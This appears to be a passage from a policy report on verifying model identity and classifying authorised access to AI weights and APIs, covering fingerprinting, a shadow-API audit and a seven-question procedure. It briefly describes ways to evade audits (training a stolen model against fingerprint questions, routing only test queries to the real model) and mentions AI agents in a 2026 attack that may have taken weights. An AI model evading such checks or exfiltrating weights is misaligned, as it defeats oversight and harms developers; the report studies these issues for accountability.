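*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes. The method finds 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives, then puts them to the suspect model. In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B with further training gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10.

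The test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The method found 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly matched about 1% of the unrelated ones. The related pairs included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models, so a fingerprint can survive changes that break a signature.

Four older methods found only 7% to 19% of the related pairs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) had claimed high detection and almost no false matches for one of them, LLMPrint, across about 700 suspect models. Much of the difference arises because the new test often took a fingerprint using plain text and then questioned the suspect model in a chat format, which the older methods handled poorly. When both stages used plain text, the best older method found 81.6% of related pairs and the new method found 89.8%. Error rates from one kind of test may therefore poorly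 predict error rates in another.

Even a low error rate causes trouble when a developer tests many models. Suppose Brightwell runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate on a site that holds 2,000 models unrelated to its own. It should expect about 20 false matches (2,000 × 0.01). If the site also holds ten real copies and the test finds 87.8% of them, Brightwell will have about 29 matches, roughly 20 of them false. If it sent a takedown notice for every match, most of the notices would accuse people who had not copied its model.

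A match is stronger evidence if Brightwell already has a reason to suspect that model. If someone uploaded it the evening after Owen copied the weights, and it has the same unusual number of layers as Brightwell's, a coincidence is much less likely. However, someone who knows which questions a test uses could train a stolen model to answer them differently, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin did not test their method against such training.

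Correctly matching a copy to the model it derives from does not show that the copy is unauthorised. Thousands of models are lawfully derived from Meta's Llama 2 and should match it, as should Miqu, which Mistral built from Llama 2. The match would be the same for the copy Mistral's customer was allowed to hold and the copy the customer's employee posted.

A match also does not always mean that someone copied the weights, because a distilled model may match the original without containing any of its weights. If Brightwell found such a model, it might have a contract claim against the customer who collected the answers, but it could not accuse anyone of stealing the weights. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that nobody should accuse a person of unauthorised use on a fingerprint alone, and that investigators should read it alongside licensing and development records.

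### The "Real Money, Fake Models" audit

Fingerprints can also test whether an endpoint runs the model its seller advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited services they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to restricted models on the seller's own credentials, serve customers in blocked regions, and do not disclose where the access comes from. Many relays fit that description, but a shadow API may never contact the official provider.

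The researchers began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024. Among the 2,113 with public code, they found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of which called a shadow API. They searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, checked those projects for new addresses, and repeated this until they found no more. They found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used.

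The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They chose these services because all three were popular and publicly accessible, and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, they gave each endpoint competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. For one model from each developer, they added medical and legal questions and tests of how the model handled harmful requests. They ran each test three times.

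| | Service A | Service E | Service H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | An individual | An individual | A registered company |
| Price of GPT-5 against the official price | The same | 29% lower | 9% higher |
| Endpoints that matched a different model | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average fall in science and mathematics | 9.81 points | 2.64 points | 6.46 points |
| Average fall in medicine and law | 16.96 points | 15.71 points | 14.75 points |

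Accuracy fell most on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but about 37% through the three services. The services also made the model look safer than it was. Under one attack meant to bypass its safeguards, its harmfulness score was 0.90 on the official API and about 0.67 on the services.

The fingerprint test identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, even though the fall on MedQA suggested that they had swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but saved money by turning off, or sharply limiting, the reasoning it does before it answers. If so, the buyers got Gemini, but a much worse version than they had paid for.

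To identify the models, the researchers used LLMmap, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for what it sold as GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

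Some of the 11 mismatches are more suspicious than others. Only four pointed to another developer's model. In four others, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the buyer had asked for GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller has little reason to swap in a larger or newer model, so LLMmap may have misidentified similar models in these cases.

The results for GPT-5 at services A and E are also puzzling. LLMmap matched it to GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, but its mathematics score fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. Their own check shows that this depends on the test, because Qwen2.5-7B nearly equalled GPT-4o-mini in science (42.93% against 44.61%) but did far worse in mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%). It seems more likely that the services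 mixed models, or that LLMmap misidentified the model as the nearest of the 60 it was built to identify.

The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three that served the model they claimed to serve and three that substituted another. It wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so error alone probably does not explain all 11 mismatches. But the test covered only three kinds of substitution, and the error rate could be higher for other models.

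The study is good evidence that these three services often failed to provide what the official APIs did, and weaker evidence about exactly which models they used. The researchers do not extend the test results to the other 14 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote. They tested no Claude models, so the study does not show how often relays that advertise Claude supply something else.

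### Comparing an endpoint with the official service

A statistical test can detect that an endpoint differs from the official API without identifying the endpoint's model. Suppose a tester asks the official API to name a colour 100 times and gets "blue" 60 times, then asks a reseller's endpoint 100 times and gets "blue" 35 times. The tester calculates the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if both ran the same model in the same way. If that probability is below 5%, the tester concludes that the two differ.

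Model Equality Testing (MET) applies this idea to whole responses. Zhang and colleagues used it alongside LLMmap, and MET found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about three differences would be expected by chance if every endpoint served the advertised model. But MET missed 18.67% of substitutions in the researchers' own trial, so passing the test is only weak evidence that an endpoint serves the advertised model.

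A seller can greatly weaken the test by replacing only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that once a provider sent 20% of requests to another model, MET detected it about 5% of the time, no better than chance. A seller might also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary use.

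Honest sellers can also complicate the comparison by adding hidden instructions or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these choices from cheating. It uses the advertised model's weights to measure how unlikely that model would be to give each answer. Changing a setting makes all the answers somewhat more or less likely, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that stand out.

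The company tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints and falsely accused each one at most 6.9% of the time. When a seller replaced 10% of answers, the company caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never caught a seller replacing 10% of answers.

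Only someone with the advertised model's weights can run this test, so outsiders can use it to check openly published models but not Claude. Someone without the weights can compare a relay with Anthropic's official API, but needs permission to use that API. Mei, the programmer in Chengdu, does not have that permission, so she is poorly placed to check what she has bought. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer a simple service for checking a model's identity.

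### When the buyer has another model

Mei's access to Claude through Dewi's account was grey. If the relay sends her requests to Qwen2.5-7B instead, she may have full permission to use it, because Alibaba published that model under the Apache 2.0 licence, even though she meant to use a model she had no permission for.

Her complaint is then against the relay, for selling her the wrong product. Anthropic may object to the relay's use of Claude's name, but Mei has not accessed Anthropic's computers. If the substitute were a leaked model running on the relay's own server, the model's developer would have a claim against the relay as a later holder of the weights, while Mei would only be sending questions to the model.

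If a relay replaces one answer in ten, the source of each answer has to be identified separately. If Mei sends 50 requests in a day, about 45 may reach Claude through Dewi's account and five may go to Qwen. A test that detects the substitution may not show which five answers came from Qwen.

### Contracts, invoices and account records

Testing a model cannot show when permission to use it began or ended. Castle Freight's copy of Brightwell's smaller model gave the same answers on 1 July as on 30 June, and only the contract shows that Castle's permission had ended in between. The contract also shows who else could receive the model and what they could use it for.

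Anthropic's account records can show which account sent a request, when, and from what internet address. If requests from Dewi's account arrive day and night from a server in California while she is in Indonesia, that suggests she has handed it over. The records can also show whether someone kept using an account after receiving a letter withdrawing permission, which may matter under computer access law. But the name on the account may be false, and the records usually trace requests only as far as the relay.

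Invoices help to show where a reseller gets its supply. Suppose a relay bills its customers for 900 million tokens of Claude in June, but its invoices from Anthropic and its cloud hosts cover only 500 million. The other 400 million must have come from someone else's accounts or another model, or the relay invented them to inflate its bills. The invoices cannot show which of these happened. Mei's receipt shows only that she paid for something the relay called Claude.

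Knowing who receives the money also helps. Zhang and colleagues looked for a legal owner, a registration number, terms of service and a company payment account at each of the 17 services. Individuals collected the payments at 15 of them. A large approved reseller would normally issue company invoices, so payment to a personal Alipay account is a warning sign, though it does not prove the access is unauthorised.

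Company registration doesn't prove that a service is honest either, though it does identify the company a buyer could ask for a refund. Service H was the only one of the 17 with a registration that the researchers could verify in China's official internet records, and half of its endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

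## A procedure for classifying a transfer

An investigator who knows which model is involved and has the contracts and account records can classify most transfers by answering seven questions. The procedure is this report's own synthesis of the contracts, statutes and court decisions described above, and no court or regulator has adopted it. Each classification covers one person's use of one model on one date.

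### The seven questions

1. What passed, a file or a service? This does not decide whether access is authorised, but it determines which permission to look for and who can end the use. Castle Freight received the weights of one Brightwell model and API access to another, so each needs its own classification.
2. Did the chain begin with a real grant? Trace the access back from the user, one handover at a time. If the trail leads to a thief, or to a stranger who found a key that nobody had offered, everyone after that point is unauthorised, and the investigator can skip to question 6. If it leads to the developer or to someone the developer empowered, continue. If somebody obtained the grant by fraud, the answer may be unsettled.
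3. Could each giver pass it on? If one giver lacked that power, access is grey for everyone further along, whatever the later parties agreed among themselves. Someone who holds a public licence has permission directly from the developer, even if the file came from a stranger.
4. Was the use within scope? Compare the user, place, purpose and software with the terms. If any of them falls outside, access is grey, and the result should name the limit.
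5. Was the permission still in force? If it had ended, access is grey from that day, but earlier use keeps its classification.
6. Did the transfer need a state licence? Record the answer separately. A missing licence does not cancel the developer's permission, and a licence does not replace it.
7. Did the developer later approve? Clear approval makes access authorised from then on. It reaches back to the start only if the giver had claimed to act for the developer. Silence changes nothing, and no approval from the developer makes up for a missing state licence.

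The result should include the person, the date and the failed test. For the software firm that received Brightwell's smaller model from Castle, the result would be "Software firm, 20 April: grey, giver had no power to pass access on." By August the transfer also fails a second test, because Castle's own contract has expired. The result should list both failures, since Brightwell could renew Castle's contract without giving the firm permission.

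Some arrangements share features of both transferring a file and providing a service. Manifold's *Will OpenAI allow near full access to the weights*, a question on a play-money prediction market, describes an outside auditor who can log in to a computer and examine practically all of a model's weights but would find it very hard to download them. OpenAI could end that access by closing the login, as with a service. But the auditor would see the weights themselves, so an export lawyer should treat the arrangement more like the transfer of a file.

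The date test can also give different answers for different routes to the same model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore the model on its own platform and apps on 1 July, but told customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only that it would return "as quickly as possible".

Whether a state licence is needed can depend on facts that the developer's terms do not cover. For example, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre may therefore need a licence to serve one Chinese customer but not another, depending on what each one runs.

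### Several results in one chain

Mei, the programmer in Chengdu, reaches Claude through a relay that uses the account of Dewi, a student in Indonesia. If Dewi asks Claude for help with an essay, her use is authorised. The relay's use of her account is grey, and so is Mei's. Each use is classified separately because Anthropic's approval of Dewi's account lets her work on her essay without anyone else's permission, but does not extend to Mei.

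A single label also doesn't show changes over time. Someone with the leaked copy of Llama 3.1 405B could become authorised the next day by accepting Meta's licence. The label "leaked model" would remain accurate, because it describes how the file got out, not what the holder may do now.

People with the same classification can face very different consequences. Petra, who uploaded Brightwell's leaked model, and Hannah, who downloaded it much later, both have grey access, but only Petra knew where the file came from. A company deciding whom to sue therefore needs a record of what each person knew as well as the classification.

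### Consent, law and control

The procedure classifies a transfer mainly by whether the developer consented to it. A lawyer might prefer to ask how a court would rule, and a security team might care more about whether the developer can still monitor and stop the use.

The best argument for consent is that someone can usually find out what it covers. Brightwell knows what it agreed with Castle and can check the contract in an afternoon, whereas a lawsuit may take years. The same contract applies whether Castle's planners are in Leeds or Dubai. Consent is therefore the natural basis for enforcement, such as closing an account, refusing a customer or sending a notice.

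The developer's consent is a poor test when someone else's permission is what matters. If an attacker takes over a hospital's server to run a model with published weights, we would classify the break-in as authorised if we checked only for permission to use the model and not the hospital's permission to use its server.

A court's verdict matters most for liability, because only a court can order someone to pay damages or go to prison. A court can also consider what someone knew, which a developer's list of approved users doesn't record. The law rightly treats Hannah more gently than Petra because of what each of them knew, even though Brightwell approved neither.

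The law is often unclear when someone needs to classify a transfer. Mayer Brown describe two readings of the June 2026 letter that restricted Fable 5. On the broad reading, foreigners' ordinary use of an AI service could require a licence. On the narrow reading, the government was concerned with a model's ability to produce cyberattacks and was not claiming power over AI models in general. Anthropic might therefore have needed a licence to let a Canadian tidy a spreadsheet with Fable 5 under the broad reading, but not under the narrow one.

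A legal verdict can also change when the danger does not. Anthropic tested the weaknesses that had led to the letter and reported that several less capable models could find the same security flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the letter stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could still do with models that remained available.

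Control is the most useful basis for assessing risk. RAND (2024) points out that someone with a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to abuse the model without restriction or monitoring. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and the holder might be able to work it out from the weights.

A developer's ability to monitor or stop a user does not determine whether that user is authorised. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. National Law Review reports that the US government's evaluators judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 has permission to do almost anything with it, and Z.ai cannot monitor or stop that use. A thief using a stolen Claude key has no permission, but Anthropic can disable the key.

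A developer's ability to cut off access only helps once the developer notices the misuse. Anthropic could have cut off the Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview on the first day, but the group still had access two weeks later. A risk assessment should therefore consider how quickly the developer is likely to notice misuse, as well as whether it can revoke access.

The procedure starts with consent because the other two grounds depend on it more than the reverse. Computer access law and trade secret law both depend largely on whether somebody had permission, and a developer needs to know who has permission before it can decide whom to cut off. A team assessing danger should start with question 1 instead. If a capable model's weights are on a public website, whether the next person to download them has a licence matters little to that team.

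### Published definitions of a leak or theft

Few of the categories researchers use concern permission. Zhang and colleagues' *Real Money, Fake Models* separates documented distribution channels from shadow APIs. These categories classify the seller, so a buyer who uses a documented channel for a forbidden purpose would appear legitimate.

The word "grey" can also mislead readers of the technical literature. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of ways to steal models, calls a model a black box if an attacker can see only its outputs, a white box if the attacker knows its architecture and weights, and a grey box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. These terms describe what a person can see, regardless of permission. Owen had white-box access with Brightwell's permission, while a stranger who used the leaked xAI key would have had black-box access without permission.

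Forecasting sites offer more precise rules, because the person who writes a question has to say in advance what will settle it. Four questions on Manifold give useful definitions. *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* concerned Google DeepMind's protein-structure prediction model, whose weights the company gave only to approved applicants. *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?* is about a model that Apple ships on its devices. *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* has the most detailed rules.

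| Definition | What counts | What does not count | Proof required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, scope of its study | Theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights | Misuse of legitimate APIs, or copies of a public model | None, since it only sets the study's scope |
| Manifold, AlphaFold 3 | Weights available to the public through a channel the developer has not officially approved | Partial copies that cannot do the model's main job | Two kinds of evidence, such as matching test results and the developer's confirmation |
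| Manifold, Apple | Weights that people can download from the internet | A security researcher's demonstration | A downloadable copy |
| Manifold, four major labs | Theft of a private model's weights in a cyberattack | An attack that takes something else | The lab's own disclosure |
| Manifold, Russian actor | All of a large model's weights, or a version at least 70% of the way through training | Code or data alone, and weights obtained under a licence | A public accusation that names Russian actors |

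These definitions give different results for Joan, the hospital technician who took a Brightwell model home on a private drive. Her copy is a theft by RAND's standard. It is not a leak under the AlphaFold or Apple rules, because the public cannot get it. Under the Russian question, an insider like her would count only if she had acted for Russian interests. The question about four labs requires a cyberattack, and copying a file at work is probably not one.

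LLaMA's release by torrent in 2023 gives almost the opposite results. It would be a leak under the AlphaFold rules because the public could get the weights. It may not be a theft, because that depends on how someone took them, and an approved researcher may have posted the file. Metaculus, another forecasting site, combines the two in its question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, which covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030. That is sensible for a forecast about security, but the answer would not show whether a particular holder had permission.

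The AlphaFold rules differ most from a test of consent when a company arranges its own leak. If managers approve an upload but never say so in public, the rules still count it as a leak. Under the seven questions, the people who download that file might be authorised, because the company did agree, although they could not prove it. The Manifold rule suits a bet because traders can check only public statements.

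Manifold's AlphaFold rules treat weights as open if anyone can get them immediately by accepting terms, even restrictive ones, and as closed if someone at the company has to approve each request. Manifold's *When will Grok 3 weights become publicly available?* uses the same test. American export rules are stricter, because "published" means available without restrictions on further dissemination. A model that anyone can download immediately but nobody may share would therefore be open on Manifold but perhaps not published under the export rules.

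Most of these rules count only what somebody has discovered. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would release OPT-175B, a model that Meta shared with researchers on request. The 57 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question closed with the answer "No" on 1 January 2023. Two months later, LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way, was on 4chan. The "No" for OPT-175B was correct, but it showed only that nobody had published the model, and would have been the same if a researcher had secretly copied it for a friend.

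None of the definitions in the table deals directly with a model taken by software acting on its own. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* asks whether the AI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also took any of OpenAI's weights. Forecasters gave this a 7% chance. If it had happened, question 2 of this procedure would still apply. Nobody at OpenAI would have permitted the copy, so any outsider who ended up with it would be unauthorised, whether a person or a program had moved the file.

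### Eight cases

The last column of the table shows why a risk assessment may rank these cases quite differently from a lawyer.

| Person and date | Result | Main legal doubt | Can the developer end the use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer of an approved cloud host, during its contract | Authorised | None | Yes, through the host |
| Flatmate using a shared subscription, from the first login | Grey: subscriber had no power to share it | Whether borrowing a login is a computer crime | Yes |
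| Mei, on the day her request uses Dewi's account | Grey: Dewi had no power to pass access on, and China is outside the permitted area | Whether Mei knew | Only for that account |
| Discord member using the contractor's login, April 2026 | Grey: contractor had no power to pass access on | How the group got in | Yes, once it notices |
| Dublin firm, from the day a Chinese company buys 60% of it | Grey: owner outside scope | None under the contract | Yes, if it learns of the sale |
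| Hannah, fourteen months after the leak | Grey: Owen had no power to pass the file on | Whether copyright protects weights | No |
| Holder of WizardLM-2, after Microsoft withdrew it | Authorised | Little, if the holder keeps to the licence | No |
| User in Paris who reaches Fable 5 on 20 June 2026 | Grey: permission suspended, and state licence missing | Whether API access is an export | Yes |

The shared subscription is easy to classify once the flatmate logs in. The case is less clear when the subscriber types the flatmate's question herself and reads out the answer. Her access is probably still authorised, because she is the only person using the account.

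Accounts of the Mythos case differ on the contractor's employment status, which matters for question 5. Bloomberg described someone who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, while The Next Web refers to a person "currently employed" at a contractor. If the work had ended before April, the contractor's own permission had lapsed as well. The friends' access would be classified the same way in either case, because the contractor was not allowed to give them access even while employed.

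Fortune (2026) adds that the group based its guess on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, and that hackers had taken this information from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The leak helped the group find Mythos but gave nobody permission to use it.

The Dublin firm would be harder to classify if its ownership were divided. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of it and an Irish company owns 40%. If Anthropic adds the Chinese stakes together, they total 60% and the firm is excluded. The government's rule on remote access to chips depends instead on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster. This firm is based in Dublin and neither Chinese shareholder controls it, so it would probably not be a restricted customer under that rule. The firm could therefore lack Anthropic's permission without causing a problem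 for the data centre that serves it.

A letter from Brightwell telling Hannah where the file came from could affect her liability but not how her access is classified. If the letter also offered her a licence and she accepted it, her access would be authorised under question 7 from that day.

The holder of WizardLM-2 is authorised because Microsoft's licence was irrevocable. If Meta terminated a Llama 2 holder's licence for a breach, that holder would have grey access from the date of termination.

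The user in Paris needs three classifications. If the user got an answer on 12 June after the government's letter reached Anthropic but before the company switched Fable 5 off, the result is "authorised by the developer, state licence missing", because Anthropic's permission was still in force. A note should add that the need for a licence is unsettled. The letter placed the duty to get a licence on Anthropic, not on the user.

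Anyone who gained access on 20 June, during the suspension, lacked Anthropic's permission too. An American in Boston who used the same route would also have lacked that permission, but would not have needed a state licence. An ordinary customer in Paris was authorised again once the model returned to Anthropic's own service on 1 July.
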